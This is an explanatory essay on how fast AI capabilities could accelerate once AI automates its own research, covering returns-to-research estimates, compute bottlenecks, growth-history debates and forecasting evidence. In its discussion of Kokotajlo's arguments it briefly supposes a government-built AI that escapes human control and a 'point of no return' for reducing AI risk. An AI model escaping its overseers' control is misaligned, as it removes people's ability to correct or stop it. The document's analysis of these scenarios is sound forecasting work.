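- Running the model many times with different inputs gives a median of about 3 years. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years, and a tenth take more than 12.5.

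The median is shorter than the best-guess result partly because some runs assume that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Also, if human-level AI is easy to train, the gap can't be very large.

History provides much better evidence about the speed than about the distance. In his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. A model three times as large would need about ten times as much computing power to train, so the distance could be short. But he also points out that machines may already have automated over 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near doing the rest. AI could likewise do 20% of today's tasks long before it can do the others. Both arguments are reasonable,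 but they suggest very different distances.

The result also depends on how hard human-level AI is to train. Davidson's median guess was that training it with 2020 methods would take 10^36 computing operations, and he gave a 25% chance of a takeoff in under a year and a 50% chance of one in under three years. If his median had been 10^31 operations, he would have raised those chances to 40% and 70%.

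Davidson's model assumes that AI abilities improve continuously with research effort, so it can't be used to predict whether they will jump. He guesses that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year. His main reason is that software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and human-level AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

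### After AI takes over the research

The researcher Daniel Eth and Davidson examine this later period in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), a paper for Forethought. They argue that AI able to do all AI research could set off very fast progress without more chips. They base this on evidence that research effort has improved software quickly enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. They think there may be ways around two obstacles: training a new system takes months, and many experiments need a lot of computing power.

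Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also for Forethought, estimated how far the process would go. Their model's inputs are the initial speed-up from automating research, the returns to research, and how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. Even a high *r* produces only a modest explosion if the limit is close. They estimated the limit by asking people how much more efficient AI could become, and they warn that these estimates are especially speculative. They put about a 60% chance on more than three years of ordinary AI progress happening in under a year, and about 20% on more than ten years' worth.

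The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, divides its takeoff forecast into stages. It estimates how long each stage would take if people did all the work, then divides by how much AI would speed up the research. For example, a stage that would take people 20 years would take about ten months if AI made progress 25 times as fast. AI with better research taste (skill at choosing which ideas to test) than any human plays a large role in the forecast. Good taste could save a lot of computing power by reducing the number of wasted experiments. But no one has measured a researcher with better taste than the best human, so a forecaster has to guess how much it would help.

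### Estimates of the returns to research

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate of *r* with earlier ones. Erdil and colleagues (2024) used the history of computer chess, while Ho and Whitfill (2025) looked at language models and computer vision.

| Source | Research studied | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
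| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Suppose AI has taken over the research, λ is 0.6, and the first doubling of software takes a month. Ten doublings then take about five months if *r* is 1.89, seven and a half months if it is 1.2, and 15 months if it is 0.83. At 3.6 they still take just under four months, but at 0.4 they take 49 years. Overestimating *r* could therefore throw off a forecast of the time needed by much more than underestimating it.

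The greatest uncertainty is in how fast software has improved. Tadepalli uses four estimates, ranging from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. He sets the growth of research input at about 2.4-fold a year, based on staff numbers at AI companies. Dividing the logarithm of software growth by the logarithm of input growth gives an *r* of about 0.1 for the lowest estimate and 1.4 for the highest.

The lowest estimate leaves out improvements whose benefits depend on the amount of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but changes that depended on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years. If most improvements need ever-larger training runs, past progress may greatly overstate what AI researchers could achieve with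 a fixed number of chips.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let *T* be training compute and *C* the capability of the resulting AI:

C = min(A, T) × T

If *T* is 100, raising the software level *A* from 1 to 100 increases capability from 100 to 10,000. Any further improvement in software does nothing until the company gets more chips. However, companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. With a fixed number of chips, their researchers, human or AI, would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Past data can't show how successful that search would be.

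Chips are also necessary for testing ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of research compute *K* and cognitive labour *L*:

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily labour can replace compute. If AI can do everything a human researcher does and the number of chips stays fixed, the outcome depends on σ:

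- **σ above 1.** Extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, as before.
- **σ equal to 1.** Each input always contributes a fixed share, so progress accelerates only if (1−γ)λ is larger than β. If the two inputs have equal weight, *r* has to be above 2.
- **σ below 1.** Research effort reaches a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then run away only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

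The ceiling may still be high. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a company starts with one unit of each. If σ is 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles the company's research effort. If σ is 0.8, research effort rises 16-fold, and if σ is 0.9, it rises 512-fold. With λ = 0.6, these last two increases would initially make progress about 5 and 42 times as fast. So even a forecaster who is sure that σ is below 1 should not rule out a very fast takeoff.

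Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

But the companies' largest models also grew enormously over the same period, so a near-full-scale experiment came to need far more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking can't replace experiments at all.

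The same records therefore support both sides of the dispute. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer. This is a good reason to take the second estimate seriously, but that estimate relies on the worst data. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

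That proportion may be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The estimates of σ would stay the same if the true proportion was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the years. The second would be affected most, because Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed that the number of near-full-scale experiments a company could run never changed.

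### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Even if AI could eventually do all the research, the loop may still be weak while people do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate its present strength. They multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves.

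Progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if the product is above 1.

They set the returns to research at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. In past data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 added 6.5 points, and they assume better software has the same effect. One extra point would therefore have to increase research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

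They could only roughly estimate the actual increase in productivity per point. The score rose by 16 points between two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave researchers almost no help at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

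Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. That conclusion is more convincing because they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In another survey they cite, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a twofold gain is only about 4% per point.

But the conclusion also depends on how fast software is improving, and one estimate they list puts that at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling each year, *r* would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% a point. The fourfold figure would pass this test, but the twofold figure would not. Research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower *r* again.

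The 9% is also an average, and the effect has probably been growing. AI that can only complete a line of code barely affects the pace of research, but AI that can run experiments by itself may affect it a great deal. In a 2026 research note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

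An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's cost to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. People's progress slowed much less as spending rose. Agents like these might speed up research only until they run out of easy improvements.

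Revenue can create another feedback loop. If better AI earns more revenue, its developer can buy more chips and data, which help it build better AI. This could sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues expect such loops to be slower.

### Better researchers or more of them

The basic equation treats enough weak AI researchers as equivalent to a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students could replace one of the best people in the field. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much work each chip can do on those tasks.

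Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Each condition has its own version of *r*, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, as in the table above. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45, partly from the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The speed of efficiency improvements mattered most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those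 in the fastest fifth.

This is compatible with the finding that the feedback is currently too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research has sped up so far, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if AI kept taking over more tasks at the recent rate. A loop that is weak today could still become strong enough later. But Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest possible bottlenecks, and the possibility of an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. These omissions push his result in opposite directions, and he has no data on how large either effect would be.

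### From human researchers to AI

All these estimates of *r* come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that extra AI effort would affect software progress as extra human effort does. This is more plausible for β than for λ, because the exponent β mostly describes the problem. If the easy ways to save computing power are gone, they are gone for AI researchers too. But a much better researcher might find a new approach with easy improvements of its own, and then the old β would no longer apply.

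The exponent λ describes how well researchers work together. A thousand copies of one AI might have the same blind spots and try the same ideas, so extra copies could add less than extra people do. But the copies might also share results instantly and avoid the meetings and misunderstandings that slow down large human teams. We can't tell from staff records which effect would be larger.

If a group of researchers thinks twice as fast, it can do twice as much without duplicating any work, as long as experiments don't hold it up. This is equivalent to λ = 1. With β = 0.5, *r* would then be 2 instead of 1.2, and each doubling would take about 0.71 times as long as the last. This supports Yudkowsky's view that faster minds help more than extra ones. But faster researchers would also have to wait for experiments sooner, so the benefit depends on the value of σ, which is unsettled.

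A forecaster who puts historical numbers into a causal model therefore still has to judge whether AI researchers would resemble the people in the data. The central estimates of *r* are also close enough to 1 that a modest change in either direction could reverse the result.

Most of these models also treat AI research as a single unit, so they can't be used to tell whether one company would get far ahead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) considers several research groups that can use each other's improvements. Together they may sustain an acceleration even if none could alone. In that case, a company that kept its discoveries secret and lost access to everyone else's might lose the ability to sustain its acceleration while the rest of the field kept speeding up.

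## Whether growth history still counts once the cause of growth changes

The estimates of *r* come from records of AI research, so they at least concern the right activity. Hanson and Roodman used figures about foragers, farmers and factory workers, all of them human. If machines take over research, it is reasonable to ask why anyone forecasting takeoff should look at those figures. The case for ignoring them runs roughly as follows:

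- Human researchers and workers produced past growth.
- AI that does research would replace them as the main cause of growth.
- A regularity in results may not survive a change in what produces the results.
- People can learn something about the new cause directly, by studying AI.
- Beliefs about the shape of takeoff should therefore rest on that knowledge, and growth history adds little.

We can call this the independence argument, since it makes beliefs about takeoff independent of growth history. Yudkowsky comes closest to making it, but he stops just short of its conclusion. Hanson doesn't take the opposite extreme either. In his book with Yudkowsky, he says he thinks they agree that long-term trends are suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so". They disagree about how much weight those trends deserve.

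### Moore's law and faster engineers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every 18 months. Yudkowsky recalls asking Ray Kurzweil about a graph that extended a trend of this kind far into the future. The graph showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, later a thousand brains, and later a billion, all at the same pace. Yudkowsky asked whether the pace would stay the same once there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that such minds were exactly what would keep the trend going.

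Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards. Chips improve because engineers solve problems, so the pace depends on how hard the problems are and how fast the engineers work. If the engineers became a million times faster and chips still doubled every 18 months, the problems would have to become a million times harder at the same moment, a coincidence there is no reason to expect.

He compares the mistake to one the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve. But they had observed it while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to get unemployment down, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relation shifted. Lucas recommended modelling things that would stay the same under a new policy,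 such as people's preferences and the available technology. For chips, that means modelling how hard the problems are and how fast the researchers work.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky put the example into equations. Let *s* be the speed of computers and *t* the calendar time, in units that make the constants disappear. With human engineers,

s = e^t

Human brains run at a constant speed, so calendar time and thinking time have always passed together. The historical record therefore fits equally well with the hypothesis that chips improve exponentially with calendar time and the hypothesis that they improve exponentially with the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. More data from the human period wouldn't help to choose between them. People prefer the second because they know something about how engineers make chips.

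The two hypotheses come apart if the researchers are programs running on the chips they design. Let *y* be the thinking time that has passed for them. It passes at a rate equal to the speed of the chips, so

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is a constant, and it reaches infinity when *t* = *C*. This is the speed explosion that Chalmers credits to Solomonoff.

Yudkowsky also considers what would happen if progress stalled. Suppose human engineers would have made no improvements to chips between 2020 and 2030. If the researchers had started running on their own chips in 2008, their speed would have doubled eight times before the stall, so they would be thinking 256 times as fast and could do ten years of work in two weeks.

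He doesn't present this as a forecast. Among other things, it assumes that robots and measuring instruments speed up as much as the researchers do.

A commenter, Tim Tyler, objected that chip engineers already use computers, so Moore's law already includes the feedback. In reply, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers much newer or much older computers, and guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to 17 or 19. But if the researchers themselves ran on the chips, he said, giving them chips from six doublings in the future would make progress 64 times as fast. Another commenter thought he badly underestimated how much chip designers depend on modern computers for simulations.

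Tyler's objection is stronger than this exchange suggests. Engineers' brains may not have changed, but their tools, software and numbers have, and Intel has spent exponentially more on each generation of chips. The pace held steady because effort rose as the problems got harder. The equation leaves this out and implies that a fixed group of researchers working at a constant speed could keep up the pace forever. Hanson also complained that the model was "extremely stark" and left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models.

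So the infinite speed-up doesn't follow from Moore's law, but Yudkowsky's more modest conclusion seems right. If rising effort and rising difficulty have roughly balanced for decades, a sudden millionfold increase in effort will speed up progress for at least a while.

### When knowing the cause makes history redundant

Once a doctor has seen a clear X-ray of a leg, learning how the patient fell doesn't change the probability that the leg is broken. The X-ray then "screens off" the fall from the fracture. If the X-ray is blurred, knowing how the patient fell still helps.

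For growth history to be redundant in the same way, the following would have to hold:

P(fast takeoff | returns, history) = P(fast takeoff | returns)

"Returns" here means the returns to research once AI does it. A forecaster who doesn't know whether they are high or low has to average over the two cases:

P(fast) = P(fast | high) × P(high) + P(fast | low) × P(low)

Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.7 if returns are high and 0.1 if they are low (these figures are invented). A forecaster who gives high returns a probability of 0.5 should give a fast takeoff 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.40. If the forecaster then lowers the probability of high returns to 0.2 because of growth history, the probability of a fast takeoff falls to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.22. Growth history has nearly halved the probability, even though it matters here only as evidence about returns.

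Going from 0.5 to 0.2 requires evidence that is four times as likely if returns are low as it is if they are high. The same evidence has less effect on a forecaster who already knows more:

| Probability of high returns before history | After history | Probability of fast takeoff before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
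| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

History is completely redundant only in the bottom row. Nobody is currently close to that row, since most published ranges for *r* include values above and below 1.

But a factor of four probably gives growth history too much weight. World output depends on population, investment, trade and wars as well as research, so it is a poor guide to how quickly AI software would improve. Records of chess programs and language models are much more relevant. If the growth record were only 1.5 times as likely under low returns, the top-row forecaster's probability would fall from 0.40 to 0.34. Growth history should therefore count in the forecast but not dominate it.

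Growth history may also matter for reasons unrelated to the returns to research. The speed of takeoff also depends on how long it takes to build factories, how quickly firms adopt new methods and how easily discoveries leak to competitors. Suppose a forecaster is certain that returns are high and gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.7. The record of slow adoption could still lower that probability to 0.5. To ignore growth history entirely, the forecaster would have to understand every step between better AI software and their measure of takeoff.

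### Trends that outlived their causes

The independence argument relies on the claim that a regularity may not survive a change of cause. This is true, but some regularities do survive. Yudkowsky mentions that Moore's law has continued across many types of hardware, and that someone could use this to defend Kurzweil's graph. A trend can also end without any big change in its causes. Yudkowsky's example is house prices, which rose for a long time and then fell.

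Yudkowsky suggests that Moore's law may have lasted because Intel adjusted its research spending to match what the industry expected, though he hadn't been able to check this. If so, the trend survived because people worked as hard as they needed to stay on schedule. A company whose engineers could design the next chip in a week would have little reason to wait 18 months, especially if its competitors had similar engineers.

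Humans remained in charge of the research through all these changes in hardware. The trend continued when engineers changed what they were making, which is weak evidence that it would continue if AI replaced the engineers.

Hanson's method is less vulnerable to this objection than Kurzweil's. Each speed-up in Hanson's series had a different cause, so pointing out that the cause will change again doesn't refute him.

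Yudkowsky replies by asking why the earlier transitions were similar and whether the cause of that similarity still operates. Hanson has no detailed answer. Farming and industry both relied on much the same human brain, so only the step from animals to humans changed what was doing the thinking. If that change is what matters, Hanson has one relevant case, which isn't enough to estimate how much such transitions vary. His series is still good evidence that growth can speed up enormously, but it is little help in estimating how large the next speed-up will be.

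The claim that people can study the new cause directly also has problems. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave plenty of room for error when nobody can observe the important quantities. He imagines a critic asking who has ever measured the "difficulty" of designing a chip. He reasonably answers that the weakness of causal models doesn't make reference classes any better. Both methods could be poor guides to something this new.

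In practice Yudkowsky uses history to choose between causal models. He would reject any account of AI research that conflicts with what has already happened. For example, if someone predicted that AI would soon stop improving because research problems get harder too quickly, he would ask how human engineers had managed exponential progress on chips, whose power doubled in less time than Intel's spending did.

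This is a sensible way to use the past, but it contradicts the conclusion of the independence argument. If historical records can rule out some models of AI research and support others, they affect beliefs about takeoff. A forecaster has to use them to test an explanation of what causes growth rather than simply extend the curve.

### AI in place of people

Economists' explanation of past growth, for example, leads to a prediction about AI. The feedback Kremer described between population and ideas weakened once richer people began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can buy more computers even if it doesn't produce more people.

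The algebra is almost the same as Kremer's. Suppose AI workers can do every job, each costs *c* a year to run, and the economy spends a fixed share *s* of its output *Y* on them. The number of AI workers is then

M = sY/c

Let *A* be the level of technology. If we ignore the human workers, output is *Y* = *A* × *M*^α, with α between 0 and 1 because energy and materials are limited. Putting the two equations together gives

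M^(1−α) = sA/c

If technology grows at a rate *kM*, in proportion to the number of workers, then

growth rate of M = kM/(1−α)

Replacing people with machines in Kremer's model still gives hyperbolic growth. If better technology also makes AI workers cheaper to run, growth accelerates even more.

The model can also allow for ideas getting harder to find. With the exponents λ and β from the research-feedback equation, growth accelerates if the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1−α. If α = 0.5, the returns need only be above 0.5, whereas for software research on a fixed stock of chips they had to be above 1. The threshold is lower here because growing output pays for more computers, but the loop is also slower because computers take time to build.

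*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, makes the same connection. According to the post, most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. Growth would typically start accelerating before full automation, as long as automation was faster than in the past. The post cites a 2021 report by Davidson. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, the economist Benjamin Jones praised that report for its balanced treatment of growth models and competing views of the historical record.

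According to the post, if better data showed that growth hadn't been accelerating through most of history, the theory would still imply explosive growth. The overall case would be somewhat weaker, though, because the past would no longer provide an example of the feedback at work. That seems the right way to treat Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient figures, which remove some support for the theory but give little reason to think it false.

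The post also uses growth history to answer people who demand extraordinary evidence for any forecast that breaks with constant growth. Growth has been roughly constant for only a small part of human history. It has accelerated before, whether smoothly or in a few large steps, so another acceleration would have precedent.

The inside and outside views largely agree here. History supports the idea that more thinkers produce faster growth, but judging whether machines can be those thinkers requires knowledge of AI. If people still have to do even a few essential jobs, those jobs could limit growth across the whole economy.

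However, the agreement covers only the acceleration, not whether one project would get far ahead. The model's curve, which has an exponent of 1, also counts as slow on Christiano's test. Someone who expects a sudden jump needs a further reason for it, such as a threshold in AI ability.

### Output as a late effect of AI

Kokotajlo objects to relying on growth figures for a different reason. He argues that faster economic growth would be an effect of better AI, and probably a late one. Using past growth to predict when powerful AI will arrive is therefore like using past temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. Temperature depends on how much fuel is burned, so a forecaster should look at what determines fuel use.

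He is mainly interested in what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this could easily come before world output speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Designing new products and building factories for them takes years, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two. A government might also keep its best AI secret instead of selling its services.

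Kokotajlo also describes two cases in which Christiano's test is misleading. In one, companies are so slow to use gradual advances in AI that world growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300%, which counts as a fast takeoff. In the other, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI escapes human control almost at once but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so this counts as a slow takeoff.

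Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still close to its old trend. A commenter disputed the example using estimates of British population, which grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast for the time, then by 0.39% a year until 1700 and 0.76% until 1820. So growth had sped up in at least one conquering country well before the change was obvious in the world total. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

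Christiano was not convinced by the wider argument either. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano expects output to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier ones and so could put each generation of AI to work in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Another commenter pointed out that technologies such as the electric dynamo may have slowed growth at first, because firms had to spend money reorganising. The disagreement is largely about whether AI will spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did, so evidence about past adoption is relevant.

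The comparison with temperature is also imperfect because output is partly a cause of AI progress, not just an effect, since it pays for the chips and researchers that produce better AI. But AI spending can rise without the economy growing faster than usual, because companies can spend a larger share of existing output on AI. Kokotajlo is therefore right that normal growth figures are weak evidence against a takeoff in the next few years. His argument equally undermines attempts to date the arrival of powerful AI from Roodman's curve.

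He argues only that world output is a bad guide to whether AI's abilities will rise smoothly or jump, and he leaves open which will happen. When a commenter suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google, which reflect what investors expect AI to earn later, he agreed that they would be a significantly better measure, though still not a great one.

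## Whether research on forecasting favours the outside view here

Even someone who doubts that past growth resembles AI takeoff may have a reason to rely on the growth record. Psychologists have found that people often forecast badly when they reason from the details of a case, and that asking how similar cases went can help. If this is also true of AI takeoff, a loosely matching record might be a better guide than a careful causal argument. But the research mostly concerns students' assignments, railways and political events less than a year away.

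### Students and their deadlines

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of people's tendency to expect their own project to go to plan even when they know that similar ones ran late. In the first, the researchers asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 34 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30% of the students finished by the date they had thought most likely. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case in which "everything went as poorly as it possibly could".

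The predictions were still informative. Students who expected to take longer tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Adding three weeks to every prediction would have removed the average error and, unlike giving every student the class average, kept what the students knew about their own theses.

In another study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts concerned their plans, 7% their past experience and 3% possible problems.

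Buehler and colleagues then tested whether thinking about the past would help. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, due in either one or two weeks, and varied what the students did before predicting when they would finish it.

| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error (days) | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
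| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and described how this one could go the same way | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling the past did little by itself. Students who also connected it to the new exercise were no longer too optimistic on average, because they had become as likely to guess too late as too early, but their individual predictions were no more accurate.

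A pure outside view would have done worse. The students said they typically finished assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline. Half had one week and half had two, so predicting that they would do the same again gives an average of about 9.2 days, which is roughly two and a half days too long. The students who made no special use of the past underestimated by only 1.3 days on average. Buehler and colleagues admit that they had no compelling evidence that people could use memories of their past performance to predict more accurately.

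In the last study, 123 other students predicted when members of the group with no special instructions would finish. These observers paid much more attention to past performance and were too pessimistic by 1.7 days. Most people who forecast AI takeoff are observers too, since they predict what other people and machines will do. We can't assume that they are too optimistic about speed just because students are too optimistic about their own essays.

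### Railways, roads and tunnels

The planning expert Bent Flyvbjerg found similar optimism in far more expensive projects. His paper *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) reports average cost overruns of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

His remedy is reference class forecasting. A planner collects similar finished projects, works out how often they went over budget and by how much, and places the new project in that distribution. For example, the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost about £320 million, a base cost of £255 million plus a 25% allowance for contingencies. Consultants used past rail projects instead and estimated that it needed a 57% allowance, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget.

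This is good evidence that promoters' estimates need correcting. Flyvbjerg attributes the errors partly to optimism, but he also thinks many planners deliberately understate costs because their cities are competing for the same money. A forecast based on past overruns corrects for that dishonesty as well as for honest mistakes, so the outside view's advantage over an honest causal forecast is probably smaller than his figures suggest. The correction for dishonesty may still be relevant to forecasts from AI companies that are trying to attract investors.

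Flyvbjerg says his method helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them but use familiar technology. For example, a city building its first tram can learn from other cities. He concedes that suitable reference classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that a method based on precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any before.

He also lets planners depart from the class if they have evidence that their estimates are better than other people's were. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) similarly says that an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or give clear evidence for a different level of risk. So even for trams, the forecast starts from the class record, and specific evidence can change it.

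### Tetlock's tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting competition held by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events, mostly months to a year ahead.

The usual measure of accuracy was the Brier score. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains how to calculate it: square the gap between each probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), then add up the squares. Someone who gave 75% to the correct one of two outcomes scores

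(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

The project gave some volunteers a short course that included advice on base rates (how often similar events have happened). Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. But the course also covered common biases and the use of statistical models, so the improvement doesn't show how much the advice on base rates helped. Other volunteers learned to build scenarios by examining their assumptions, the forces at work, and the best and worst cases. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that both kinds of training improved accuracy by around 10%. This weakens the case for citing the tournaments as a victory for the outside view, because building scenarios is much closer to the inside view.

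The best evidence for base rates comes from forecasters who recorded which parts of their training they had used. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that forecasts using "comparison classes" had an average Brier score of 0.17, against 0.26 for the next-best technique. On a question with two outcomes, that is like giving the correct outcome a probability of 71% instead of 64%. The gap is large, but the forecasters chose when to use each technique. They could use a comparison class only if they could think of one, and questions with obvious precedents were probably easier anyway.

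Base rates were also only part of the winning approach. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the project's success to training, teamwork, grouping the best forecasters together, and better ways of combining their forecasts. Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting for the details of the case.

The time spans are a bigger problem. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out, and he knows of no evidence that anyone can predict more than the obvious about politics or the economy ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy notes that older long-range forecasts are also difficult to score because many were too vague to check.

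A later study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, followed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years. Specialists' detailed knowledge helped them do better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers had chosen things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance, so the results are a poor guide to a period of very rapid change.

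### Many draws from one barrel

Yudkowsky accepts the research on everyday projects. In *Planning Fallacy*, he tells people to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever seems special about their own. But he objects to treating AI takeoff as the same kind of problem.

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) compares a student's next assignment to another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The old assignments resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble one another, and much the same causes affect them all. Under those conditions, the essay argues, a forecaster can reasonably rely on the past result alone. The computer exercise suggests that even this can go wrong. The invention of farming and an AI that improves itself do not obviously resemble each other that closely or share the same causes.

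The number of draws matters as well. If a new case comes from the same barrel as *n* earlier ones, its chance of falling outside their range is

2/(n + 1)

Flyvbjerg had data on 172 road projects, so the chance that a new road's overrun will fall outside their range is about 1%. For Hanson's three speed-ups, the same formula gives the 50% chance mentioned earlier, and that figure assumes they belong in the same reference class as AI.

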